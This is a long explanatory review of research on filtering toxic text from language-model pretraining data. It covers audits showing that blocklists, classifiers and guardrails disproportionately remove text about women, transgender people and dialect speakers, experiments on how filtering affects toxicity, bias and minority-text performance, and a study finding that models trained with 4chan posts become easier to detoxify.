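Most of the filters were more likely to keep transcripts of conversations between speakers of the dialect than their tweets or hip hop lyrics. But such transcripts are rare on the web, and Deas and colleagues conclude that the choice of sources may affect representation more than the choice of filter.

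The text that survives filtering may also represent African American English badly. The annotators thought that 51% of the C4 texts with features of the dialect were probably not written by native speakers. Most of those texts didn't appear to have a human author, and some came from companies imitating the dialect on social media. The annotators also judged that about a quarter of the surviving texts reinforced stereotypes, but this estimate is weak because they agreed little on which ones. The blocklist had removed some stereotyped text, as intended, but missed swear words that were respelled or partly starred out.

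### Whose names disappear

Developers rarely check whether their filters affect some groups more than others. In their survey of technical reports, Stranisci and Hardmeier name one exception, the team behind the Allen Institute's open dataset Dolma, which tested its toxicity classifier on several dialects of English. Stranisci and Hardmeier themselves compared seven filters to measure the effect on people of different sexes and origins.

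Researchers took five samples of about 103,000 English documents each from Common Crawl's August 2024 snapshot. They found the names of people in the documents and looked those people up in Wikidata, a public database, which gave an average of 128,025 mentions per sample. They then counted how many mentions each filter would remove. "Post-colonial" in their results covers people from formerly colonised countries and from minorities such as African Americans.

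| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock blocklist | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase blocklist | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective (threshold 0.8) | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Dolma toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Profanity-check classifier (threshold 0.8) | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
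| Quality, modelled on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality, modelled on OpenWebText | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that harm filters systematically make women less visible. The evidence is clear for the Shutterstock list, the Dolma classifier and the open-source tool profanity-check, which all removed mentions of women at a much higher rate than mentions of men. The differences were negligible for Perspective, and Hatebase removed slightly more mentions of post-colonial men than of Western women.

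Part of the gap comes from pornography. Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed, but it was not among the most common occupations of Western women in the full samples. Many developers would want to remove such pages, and Stranisci and Hardmeier accept that the effect is not necessarily bad. But the men whose mentions the filters removed had occupations much like those of men in general.

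The quality classifiers had by far the largest effect, but in the other direction, removing more mentions of men than of women. A developer who examined only the toxicity filter would therefore miss the step that most affects who appears in the data. However, the comparison covers only people with a Wikidata entry, so it provides little evidence about text by or about ordinary members of a group.

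The choice of classifier affects which sentences a filter removes and how many. Profanity-check flagged only 36% of the sentences that the Dolma classifier flagged.

### Transgender people, women and Central Americans in the 2026 audit

In a June 2026 audit, Stranisci and colleagues searched 102,727 English documents from Common Crawl for sentences that mentioned a gender identity or a region of origin, and ran four data filters and three guardrails on them. The filters were the two blocklists, the Dolma classifier, and HateBERT, a version of BERT retrained on posts from banned Reddit communities. The guardrails were Llama Guard, Qwen3Guard, and MD-Judge, which was released with a safety benchmark.

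| System | Cisgender mentions flagged | Transgender mentions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock blocklist | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Hatebase blocklist | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| Dolma classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama Guard | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% |

Of the four filters in the paper, only the Shutterstock list flagged transgender mentions more often. Hatebase flagged them less often, apparently because it contains few slurs against transgender people, and the other two showed little difference. For the filters, these figures don't support the paper's conclusion that all the filters and guardrails over-flag marginalised groups.

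The three guardrails were more consistent, and all of them flagged transgender mentions more often than cisgender ones, and women more often than men. Llama Guard, for example, flagged 30.1% of sentences that mentioned women and 19.4% of those that mentioned men. The guardrails' results also overlapped most with those of the Shutterstock list, which suggests that they flag much the same sexual vocabulary. If so, a company that trains a model on data filtered with a blocklist and then adds a guardrail may suppress the same subjects twice.

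Stranisci and colleagues calculated these percentages on 72,659 sentences that at least one filter had already flagged, not on all sentences about each group. The percentages therefore cannot show what share of the text about transgender people a filter would remove from a crawl. They are also puzzling, because if every sentence had been flagged by at least one of the four filters, the filters' rates for each group would add up to at least 100%. For cisgender mentions they add up to only 77%, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

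A filter can also flag pages about one group more often without having a higher error rate on them. If web pages that mention transgender people are pornographic more often than other pages, even a perfect pornography filter would flag a larger share of them. The filtered data would still lose text about transgender people, and better classifiers alone wouldn't prevent that.

The most extreme results concern Central America. The Shutterstock list flagged 99.3% of sentences that mentioned people from the region, Qwen3Guard flagged 98.7%, and Llama Guard flagged 95.9%. Llama Guard flagged only 26.2% of sentences about other regions. The Dolma classifier flagged 8.1% of the Central American sentences. Rates this high for the other three filters may come from a few texts repeated many times, such as copies of one sexual advertisement. The paper does not report how many sentences mentioned each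 region, so its figures are not good evidence of a general bias against Central Americans.

The audit relies on its two student annotators to judge which removals were justified. They would have kept 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged and 88.5% of what the filters flagged. They gave the same answer on 85% of the 500 sentences, but much of that agreement could be chance, since they voted to keep most of them. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.46, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

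The panelists' reasons show why agreement was only moderate. They marked 41 sentences for removal because the sentences treated sex workers as commodities, but recommended keeping 22 others because removing them would make sex workers less visible. One sentence they wanted to keep was an advertisement for call girls in Hyderabad. They also wanted to keep 76 sentences for practical information, such as how doctors examine warts, and 16 because they were first-person testimony. Another panel might well keep the medical advice and remove the advertisement.

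### What filters miss

Data filters can remove harmless pages and still let harmful ones through. Mendu and colleagues prompted GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to label a million pages from each of Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. The labels separate "toxic" pages, which promote harm, from "topical" ones, which discuss a harmful subject for a legitimate purpose such as news or education. The toxic label covers pornography, misinformation and instructions for crime or self-harm, as well as abusive language.

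| Share of pages | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, all kinds | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| Toxic, sexual | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Toxic, hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Topical, all kinds | 3.4% | 6.8% | 10.6% |

C4 and FineWeb contain much less sexual material than the raw crawl, but the share of pages that promote hate or violence is no lower. The pages come from different crawls, so this is not a strict before-and-after comparison. Filters also remove shopping pages and other low-quality text, which can raise the share of everything that remains. Still, a "clean" dataset may not contain less hostility towards minorities than the raw crawl.

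Existing classifiers miss many toxic pages. Mendu and colleagues had two experts label 491 web pages, and Perspective found only 51% of the toxic ones. HateBERT found 29% on a larger test set labelled using the GPT-4o prompt. The 80% detection rate for hateful pages in the hypothetical example above is optimistic by comparison.

The GPT-4o prompt did better, finding 79% of the toxic pages in the experts' set, but only 61% for hate and violence. It often misclassified pages that report a hateful statement without endorsing it, as news articles do. A smaller model trained on its labels, which would take less compute to run on a whole crawl, found 44% of the pages promoting hate and violence. The prevalence figures came from the same GPT-4o prompt, so its errors make them less reliable too.

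Both kinds of mistake may have the same cause. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) argues that automated systems judge harm by vocabulary instead of by what a message does. Such systems can flag a reclaimed slur between friends, because the same word appears in abuse, and miss a threat that is politely worded. The paper cites an earlier test in which four hate-speech classifiers correctly recognised only 18% to 40% of harmless sentences containing reclaimed slurs, although they handled ordinary swearing almost perfectly.

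Three researchers tested five open systems, from a word list to two recent guardrails, on hateful and harmless sentences in 11 languages. Two of the three work for Tuteliq, a safety-software company that has an interest in the claim that existing tools fall short. The systems did worse than individual native speakers in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but remained close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet.

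If a filter's classifier recognises almost nothing in a language, it may wrongly flag very little text in that language. An audit that counts only the harmless text removed could then rate that language as the most fairly treated.

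## Does removing toxic text make a model less biased?

When developers remove toxic text before pretraining, the model produces less toxic text. The effect on bias is less clear. One small model trained without toxic sentences had a weaker preference for stereotypes, but filtering made a larger model worse at predicting text by and about minorities. No published experiment appears to have tested whether filtering changes how a model treats job applicants.

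### Filtered models produce less toxic text

For *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind trained a language model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4. They then trained the same model from scratch on each of three filtered versions of C4, which left out every document that Perspective scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. These thresholds are much stricter than the 0.7 to 0.9 that the researchers consider advisable for moderating comments.

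They tested the models with the half-sentences from RealToxicityPrompts, generating 25 continuations of each. The table shows how often Perspective rated at least one of the 25 as toxic.

| Model | Documents kept | After harmless prompts | After toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No toxicity filter | 100% | 44% | 87% |
| Data filter at 0.2 | 85% | 28% | 63% |
| Data filter at 0.1 | 57% | 20% | 56% |
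| Data filter at 0.05 | 22% | 17% | 41% |
| Output filter only | 100% | 5% | 31% |
| Data filter at 0.05 and output filter | 22% | 1% | 8% |

The output filter works while the model is in use. The model writes up to four continuations, and a separate classifier picks the first one it scores as almost certainly harmless, or the least toxic one if none passes. This reduced toxic output more than the strictest data filter did, without removing any training data, and using both filters together worked best.

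Welbl and colleagues used Perspective both to choose which documents to remove and to score the results, so some of the improvement might only reflect Perspective's errors. To check, they asked people to rate 300 outputs for each model, with at least three raters per output. The raters confirmed that filtering reduced toxicity. But once the strongest methods had removed most of the real abuse, the raters judged most of the outputs that Perspective still rated as very likely toxic to be harmless.

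Many of these false alarms were about minorities. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the unfiltered model's outputs that scored above 0.5, and in 30.2% of those from the model with the strictest data filter. One of the researchers read 50 such outputs and judged about a third toxic, a third harmless and a third unclear. A developer who kept trying to lower the score at that point might mostly be teaching the model not to mention gay people.

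### Filtering hurts performance on minority text

Welbl and colleagues also measured how well each model predicted text about different groups. The usual measure is loss, which is higher when predictions are worse. The loss for each token in the text is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. A probability of 10% gives a loss of 2.3, and 5% gives 3.0.

On Wikipedia sentences about actors, the unfiltered model did about equally well for women and men, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Filtering the training data raised the loss for both, but more for women. The unfiltered model was also better at predicting sentences about Hispanic Americans (3.46) than about European Americans (3.68), yet filtering worsened its predictions about Hispanic Americans the most.

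Removing toxic text widened an existing gap in how well a model predicted two dialects of English. The model trained on unfiltered text already predicted tweets in African American English less well (a loss of 5.53) than tweets in mainstream English (4.77). Filtering raised the loss more for African American English, probably because toxicity classifiers too often flag this dialect and mentions of minorities as toxic.

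The strictest filter also made the model worse overall. The filtered model predicted text about as well as an unfiltered model less than a third of its size, and its accuracy on LAMBADA, a test that depends on following a long passage, fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. Discarding 78% of the documents might have caused much of this decline, regardless of which documents were removed. Welbl and colleagues don't compare their filters with removing the same number of documents at random. Differences between groups are better evidence about the effect of which documents were removed, but any large cut might also do more harm to groups that rarely appear in the data.

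Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found a similar pattern with four methods for making GPT-2 less toxic. Only one of the four acts on training data:

- **Further training on harmless text.** The researchers continued to train the finished model on non-toxic comments, so that it would forget toxic language. Gehman and colleagues had tested the same approach the year before.
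- **Steering.** A method called PPLM shifts the model's internal activations, while it writes, away from what a classifier considers toxic.
- **Adjusting word choice.** A method called GeDi uses a second, smaller model to change the probability of each next token.
- **Output filtering.** The model writes ten continuations, and the system returns the least toxic one.

All four methods leave the original pretraining data unfiltered and depend on the same collection of comments that people had labelled as toxic or harmless. Xu and colleagues measured the effect with perplexity, another way to express loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model predicts as badly as if it were guessing among 20 equally likely tokens.

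PPLM made perplexity 2.1 times as high on harmless tweets in mainstream English, but 4.3 times as high on harmless tweets that mentioned a minority identity. GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on tweets in African American English as on equivalent tweets in mainstream English, and GeDi's strongest setting raised that ratio to almost 400. PPLM and GeDi act while the model writes, so these results are weak evidence about data filters.

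Xu and colleagues also had crowdworkers compare the continuations with those of the original GPT-2. All four methods reduced toxicity, but all the altered models tended to change the subject, and further training on harmless text was the only method that didn't make the writing less fluent overall. The continuations were worse when the prompt was in African American English, so a customer who writes to a company's chatbot in this dialect might have to switch to mainstream English to get a relevant answer.

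Human raters found no clear disadvantage for African American English in the toxicity of model output. When Welbl and colleagues gave their models tweets to continue, Perspective rated more continuations toxic for African American English than for mainstream English, both before filtering (72% of prompts against 59%) and after it (22% against 14%). Human raters judged about a tenth of the unfiltered model's continuations toxic in each dialect. After filtering, they judged 2% toxic for African American English and 4% for mainstream English, too close to tell apart with 100 samples each. So the filter protected people who write in African American English from toxic replies, although it left the model worse at predicting what they write.

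A large difference in loss between groups is good evidence of bias, but a small difference doesn't mean the method is fair. Welbl and colleagues prove this for output filters, which could almost stop a model from writing about women while hardly changing its loss. Suppose a filter lets through only one in 100 of the texts a model writes about female actors. Each text then keeps at least a hundredth of its original probability, so its total loss rises by at most ln 100, or 4.6. For a text of 100 tokens, that is only 0.046 per token. In general, if a filter accepts at least a share ε of outputs, the loss per token on a text of *n* tokens cannot rise by more than −ln(ε)/*n*.

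### Recognising toxicity and answering questions

Meta's Llama 2 team kept toxic text in its training data partly because it wanted models that could recognise hate speech. Welbl and colleagues found some support for this reasoning. They trained a toxicity classifier on the internal activations of each of their models and measured its F1 score, which combines the share of toxic text it catches with the share of its flags that are correct. The score fell from 0.78 for the model trained on unfiltered text to 0.73 for the one trained on the most strictly filtered text.

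Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, provide more detailed evidence. They pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, varying the age, sources or filtering of the training data. For the filtering experiments, they used a version of C4 without its blocklist and removed documents above various Perspective toxicity scores. They also tried removing the least toxic documents instead. Another experiment tested a quality classifier, used by Google for its own models, that favours text resembling Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites.

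The table shows changes relative to a model trained on all the text. A negative number is good for toxic output but bad for the other two measures.

| Filter on C4 | Text kept | Toxic output | Toxicity recognition | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity above 0.95 removed | 98% | 0.0% | −0.7% | +0.2% |
| Toxicity above 0.9 removed | 95% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Toxicity above 0.7 removed | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
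| Toxicity above 0.5 removed | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Toxicity above 0.3 removed | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| Least toxic text removed | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |
| Low quality removed, mild filter | 91% | +7.3% | −0.1% | +2.5% |
| Low quality removed, medium filter | 73% | +11.1% | +1.2% | +1.2% |
| Low quality removed, strict filter | 46% | +9.6% | +1.8% | +0.7% |
| Highest quality removed | 73% | +9.7% | −0.9% | −3.1% |

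Toxicity filters can halve a model's toxic output with a fairly small loss in its ability to recognise toxic text. Longpre and colleagues trained every model on labelled examples before testing recognition, but the models built on filtered data still did worse. Most of the loss from the strictest filter came from two sets of hate speech written to fool classifiers. On the harder set, the score fell from 84.2 to 75.6 out of 100. Moderators would notice that drop, because people who post abuse often disguise it.

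The smaller differences could be noise, because pretraining is expensive and the team could not repeat its experiments. The paper's two results for a model trained on all of C4 differ by almost two points on one recognition test (91.2 and 93.1). But recognition fell steadily as the filter got stricter, and it also fell when the researchers filtered the Pile, a mixture of 22 sources including books, academic papers and computer code.

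In the same study, filtering with the C4 blocklist reduced toxic output by 25.6%, about as much as removing documents with Perspective scores above 0.7, but it discarded 21% of the text, compared with 14% for the Perspective classifier. For a developer who only wants less toxic output, the classifier is the better choice.

Toxicity filters also made models slightly worse at answering questions on unrelated subjects. Longpre and colleagues suggest that having less training text might explain this, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the strict quality filter removed more than half of the text and performance still rose a little. The model trained without the least toxic documents did best at recognising toxicity and improved at answering questions, though its toxic output rose by 15.6%. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) goes further by adding toxic text.

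The paper calls the part of the toxic output score that comes from prompts mentioning gender, race or religion a measure of representational bias. With the strictest toxicity filter, the share of toxic continuations of these prompts fell from 3.9% to 1.2%. This benefits the people the prompts mention, but the figure is an average across groups, so it can't show whether the model treats them more alike. Suppose a filter cut toxic continuations from 6% to 3% for prompts about Muslims and from 2% to 0.5% for prompts about Christians. The average would fall by more than half, but the rate for Muslims would go from three times the rate for Christians to six times.

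### Why quality filters made models more toxic

Every quality filter in these experiments increased toxic output, although developers might expect the opposite. The main reason seems to be that well-written text is often offensive. Longpre and colleagues found that books in the Pile had high quality scores but also more profanity and sexual content than the other sources. In both the Pile and C4, documents with high toxicity scores had higher quality scores than documents with low ones. A quality filter can therefore keep well-written toxic text while removing harmless text that is badly written.

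Tests that left out one source at a time support this explanation. Leaving books out of the Pile reduced toxic output by 6.2%, while leaving out Wikipedia raised it by 4.2%. But the explanation is incomplete, because removing the highest-quality text from C4 also raised toxic output, by 9.7%. Longpre and colleagues conclude that a single quality score can't account for the result.

Many developers use quality and toxicity filters together, so the quality filter may undo part of the toxicity filter's effect. To know how the filters affect toxic output, a developer has to test them together.

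### What stereotype tests measure

None of the results so far show whether a model reproduces stereotypes, such as that nurses are women. Researchers often test for this with two collections of English sentences, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs.

StereoSet gives a model three ways to continue or complete a text. One fits a stereotype, one contradicts it and one is unrelated nonsense. After "The new nurse parked the car and", the options might be "she went inside", "he went inside" and "soup went inside". The bias score is the percentage of examples in which the model gives the stereotyped option a higher probability than the one that contradicts it. The nonsense option tests the model's basic language ability. CrowS-Pairs works similarly but compares whole sentences, such as "Women can't drive" and "Men can't drive". On both tests, a score of 50 means no overall preference for stereotypes.

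Several features of these tests limit what a score can reveal about harm in use:

- The score counts how often a model prefers the stereotype, but not by how much. A preference of 51% to 49% counts the same as one of 99% to 1%.
- Opposite biases can cancel out. A model that always prefers the stereotype about women and always rejects the one about old people could score 50.
- A model that knows nothing also scores about 50, because it chooses at random.
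- The model only compares sentences. It doesn't read an application, weigh qualifications or decide anything.

A model could therefore score well and still rank women lower for an engineering job, or score poorly and rank them fairly because the task directs it to their qualifications. This helps explain the limited correlation between scores on such tests and bias in practical tasks.

### An experiment with small models

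Trhlik and colleagues used these two tests to find out whether toxic sentences in training data cause bias. Pretraining even a simple model like BERT takes more than 500 hours on a graphics processor, so they used a model with a similar design and trained it on the BabyLM corpus, which took just over 30 hours. They measured bias as the average of the StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs scores, and performance with tests of grammar and basic world knowledge.

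The researchers first checked whether the small model was a good stand-in for BERT. They applied several existing methods for reducing bias to both models after pretraining, such as removing the part of the internal activations that encodes gender, or continuing to train on text with swapped pronouns. The resulting changes in bias and performance were closely related across the two models, with a correlation of 0.98. This figure probably overstates how well the small model stands in for BERT, because the statistic combines bias and performance in whatever proportions give the best match, and the researchers compared only a few methods. The comparison also did not cover changes to the pretraining data.

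They then pretrained the small model on altered versions of the corpus. Classifiers had marked 3.39% of its sentences as toxic or hateful.

| Change to the corpus | Effect on measured bias | Effect on performance |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic sentences deleted | Clear reduction | Slightly worse |
| As many non-toxic sentences deleted | Smaller reduction than from deleting toxic ones | Slightly worse |
| Toxic sentences rewritten politely | Small reduction | Slightly better |
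| Gender-swapped copies added | Clear reduction | Slower learning, nearly recovered by the end |
| As many random sentences duplicated | Small reduction | Same loss as with the swapped copies |
| References to race and gender swapped at random | Larger reduction than from the gender-swapped copies | Slightly better |

Two of these rows are control experiments. Weaker models generally have lower bias scores. Trhlik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 between performance and measured bias across 16 standard models. Deleting any sentences might reduce measured bias simply by making the model worse. To rule this out, the researchers deleted the same number of non-toxic sentences. Performance fell by as much as it had when they deleted toxic sentences, but bias did not, so the content of the toxic sentences must have mattered.

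The other control concerned the gender-swapped copies. For each sentence with a gendered word, such as "He fixed the engine", the researchers added a copy with the opposite gender. This balanced the corpus but also made it 59% larger, and the repetition itself might have changed the result. When they duplicated as many random sentences instead, bias fell only a little, so the balance between genders must explain most of the improvement. They repeated the gender-swapping experiment with four different random seeds and got similar results.

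The rewriting experiment best separates the effects of toxicity and bias. Llama 3.3, a much larger language model from Meta, rewrote the toxic sentences politely while keeping their meaning. If rude words caused the bias, this should have reduced it about as much as deletion did, but the effect was much smaller. Trhlik and colleagues suspect that Llama introduced its own biases. The stereotypes may also have survived the rewriting. For example, "Women are useless drivers" could become "Women tend to find driving difficult", which is still a stereotype.

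Deleting randomly chosen sentences may not be an adequate control, because toxic sentences probably mention women and minorities more often. Deleting toxic sentences may therefore leave the model with less information about these groups in particular. Its answers to questions about them would then be closer to random, which the tests score as less biased. Deleting harmless sentences that mention the same groups equally often would show how much this matters.

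The experiment also used only one small English corpus and a model that fills in missing words instead of writing text. Trhlik and colleagues present their method as a way to use little computing power to find promising ideas, which developers would still have to confirm on larger models.

### How the results fit together

The experiments by Welbl and Trhlik appear to give conflicting results about whether removing toxic text reduces bias, but the same filter could produce both. A filter might remove many pages about gay men, some hateful and some harmless. The model would then train on fewer sentences that link gay men with a stereotype, so its stereotype score would improve. It would also train on fewer sentences about gay men of any kind, so it would predict such sentences less well.

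Nobody seems to have measured both stereotypes and performance on text by minorities in the same models. Welbl and colleagues left out the first, and Trhlik and colleagues left out the second. Trhlik and colleagues also filtered much less text, deleting about one in 30 sentences, while Welbl and colleagues deleted 15% to 78% of documents, including the harmless sentences in them. Deleting only toxic sentences might remove less text about minorities, though the filter would still depend on a classifier that flags such text too often.

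Removing the stereotypes themselves has problems too. In *When Debiasing Backfires* (2026), Zheng, Guerrerio and colleagues trained models on Wikipedia text after removing stereotyped sentences, removing mentions of a group or swapping one group for another. These changes reduced stereotypes about the group they targeted, but often shifted the models' associations with other groups, sometimes in an unrelated category. A change meant to reduce bias about gender might, for instance, increase bias about religion. Standard tests often missed these shifts, so an improved average score doesn't rule them out.

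Developers could at least search for bias directly. Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025), at IBM, built a system that finds mentions of protected groups in Common Crawl and classifies how favourably the text portrays each one. Unlike a toxicity score, the system could in principle detect the polite sentence about women drivers.

### No comparable tests on today's models

The larger models in these experiments had about 1.5 billion parameters. The training settings that Longpre and colleagues report imply about 185 billion tokens per model, roughly a thirtieth of what the Olmo 3 team collected. Their models also didn't go through the extensive post-training that modern chatbots do. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared the bias of current-size models pretrained with and without toxic text.

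Recent work on filtering has mostly measured safety rather than bias. *Safety Pretraining* describes a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained only on text with the safest rating. After ordinary training on mathematics problems, it complied with 43.8% of harmful requests, compared with 38.8% for a model trained on unfiltered text. The researchers think that a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. This result is not evidence about bias, because refusing to help with a crime is different from treating people equally. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) notes that filtering seems to remove dangerous scientific knowledge more durably than it prevents toxic behaviour.

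Researchers have tested other ways to reduce toxicity on much larger models. In *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models*, Wang, Ping and colleagues gave further training to models with up to 530 billion parameters and got the best results with text the models had generated themselves. Because this method changes a finished model, it avoids pretraining the whole model again, which is the main expense of testing a data filter.

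Developers continue to filter toxic text without a controlled test of whether this makes a model fairer. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes removing harmful content as one part of the model's safety work, alongside post-training, and outlines plans for more specific filters for individual harms. To test whether such filters also make a model fairer, a developer would have to pretrain it at least twice, once without the toxic text and once without an equal amount of other text about the same groups. The developer could then give both models the same job applications with the names swapped.

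## Can toxic training data make a model easier to correct?

The experiments on toxicity filters mostly measured base models, but few people use a base model directly. A developer might accept a more toxic base model if later correction left it less toxic than a model trained on filtered text. Kenneth Li, Yida Chen, Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg of Harvard University argue in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that this can happen. They added posts from 4chan to the training data of small models. The base models became more toxic, but after steering or preference training they were mostly less toxic than models trained without the posts.

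### Why a rare concept might be hard to suppress

A language model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers often find that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers, so that activations for toxic text, for example, lie further along that direction than activations for harmless text. Steering shifts the activations backwards along such a direction while the model writes, which in this example makes the output less toxic.

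A model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the directions that represent those concepts cannot all be at right angles to each other. When two directions overlap, shifting the activations along one also shifts them along the other. The cosine of the angle between them measures this overlap, and is 0 for directions at right angles and 1 for identical ones. If the directions for toxicity and informal speech have a cosine of 0.8, moving the activations one unit away from toxicity also moves them 0.8 units away from informality, so the model may start to sound stiff. With a cosine of 0.2, the side effect would be a quarter as large.

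Li and colleagues suspected that a concept the model rarely meets in training has to share its direction with more common ones. If so, filtering out toxic text would make toxicity harder to suppress without damaging something else. They define the entanglement of a concept *i* as its largest absolute cosine with any other concept:

E*ᵢ* = max |v*ᵢ* · v*ⱼ*|, over all *j* ≠ *i*

Here v*ᵢ* is the direction of concept *i*, scaled to length 1. The definition ignores the sign because two concepts with opposite directions are also linked, so weakening one strengthens the other.

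Some entanglement is unavoidable. If a model has *N* directions in *M* dimensions, and *N* is larger than *M*, a result known as the Welch bound says that the most entangled concept must score at least

√[(*N* − *M*) / ((*N* − 1) × *M*)]

For three directions on a flat sheet of paper, this gives √(1/4), or 0.5, which is the overlap between lines 60 degrees apart. For 12 directions in four dimensions, it gives √(8/44), or about 0.43.

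The second example matches a toy experiment in the paper. The researchers built a tiny model with four-dimensional activations and trained it on sequences from three simple generators. Each generator produced four distinct sequences, for 12 features in total. The researchers made one generator's sequences rare, then gradually more common, and trained the model ten times on each mixture. When these sequences were rare, their entanglement was unusually high. It fell sharply as they became more common, approaching the average for the other sequences, about 0.8. Even common features therefore overlapped far more than the bound requires.

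This shows that rarity can increase overlap in a model with very few dimensions relative to its number of concepts. Real language models have far more dimensions and an unknown number of concepts, so we cannot use the bound to determine how entangled toxicity is in them.

### Adding 4chan posts to Olmo-1B

For a more realistic test, the researchers pretrained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model from the Allen Institute with about a billion parameters. Every version trained on the same amount of clean text from C4. 4chan posts made up 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the training data, so the total ranged from 20.1 billion to 25.7 billion tokens. The researchers trained each version twice with different random seeds.

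The "clean" dataset, C4, still contains some hateful pages. The 4chan posts came from its "politically incorrect" board, and the researchers treated them as almost entirely toxic. They chose the 25% mixture as an exaggeration and advise against using it.

The extra posts did little harm to general ability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, versions trained on equal numbers of tokens scored 31.2% with no 4chan posts, 32.1% with 10% and 32.8% with 20%. All of these scores are low, since guessing would score 25%. The models also got steadily better at recognising toxic statements as the share of 4chan posts rose, which agrees with the earlier finding that filtering weakens recognition.

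The team examined the models' internal activations using 8,960 texts from ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and harmless statements about 13 groups, including ethnic and sexual minorities and disabled people. Olmo-1B has 384 attention heads, the components that combine information from different tokens. For each head, the team trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to distinguish toxic from harmless text using only that head's activations. On average, the probes were about one percentage point more accurate for the model trained with 25% 4chan posts than for the model trained with none.

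The difference is small, but more heads in the first model had very accurate probes, and steering uses only the best heads. Among the 50 tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction, about 11 were toxic words in the model trained on 4chan, compared with about six in the other.

Probe accuracy doesn't measure entanglement, though, because a probe could detect toxicity well along a direction that overlaps heavily with informal speech. The paper measures entanglement only in the toy model, so the proposed explanation for Olmo-1B's behaviour is still a hypothesis.

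### How well each correction worked

The researchers steered the 30 most useful heads at three strengths. They also tried instructing the model to be respectful and avoid stereotypes, and they tested two kinds of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples of good answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of answers, making the preferred one more likely relative to the other.

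The researchers tested each model with 3,000 prompts each from ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts. Perspective scored the output from 0 to 100 (most toxic). To measure damage to the model, they calculated its loss on ordinary web text, where lower is better. The table compares the model trained only on C4 with the one that responded best to steering, whose training data was 10% 4chan posts.

| Correction | C4 only: ToxiGen | C4 only: RealToxicityPrompts | C4 only: loss | 10% 4chan: ToxiGen | 10% 4chan: RealToxicityPrompts | 10% 4chan: loss |
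|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| Instruction | 32.12 | 31.00 | 2.62 | 29.07 | 24.84 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.27 | 28.00 | 2.68 | 37.62 | 25.78 | 2.71 |
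| DPO | 38.86 | 29.67 | 2.71 | 27.45 | 13.02 | 2.73 |

Without correction, the model trained on 4chan was clearly more toxic than the C4 model, but it was less toxic when both received the same correction, whichever one was used.

After supervised fine-tuning, the model trained with toxic data had only a small advantage over the C4 model, about 4% on ToxiGen and 8% on RealToxicityPrompts. After DPO, the advantage grew to 29% and 56%. DPO had little effect on the C4 model but cut the other model's RealToxicityPrompts score from 46.08 to 13.02. The paper does not explain why the two kinds of post-training differed so much.

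Adding more 4chan text helped only up to a point. With steering, toxicity fell as the share of 4chan text rose to 10%, then began to climb again, though it stayed below that of the C4 model. After DPO, the model with 15% had the best ToxiGen score. Li and colleagues say developers would have to find the right share by experiment.

### Does the advantage survive a fair comparison?

Comparing models at the same steering strength is misleading because it damaged them by different amounts. Strong steering raised the loss of the model trained on 4chan from 2.62 to 3.23, and its perplexity from about 14 to 25, which is a lot of damage for a model that has to write fluently. With the same steering, the C4 model's perplexity rose only from about 13 to 18.

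It is fairer to compare the models at a similar loss after correction. With medium steering, the model trained on 4chan had a loss of 2.85, close to the C4 model's 2.88 with strong steering. The 4chan model did much better on ToxiGen (8.19 against 19.82) but slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts (14.28 against 13.33). With only two training runs per mixture, the RealToxicityPrompts difference might be noise, but it does not favor toxic data.

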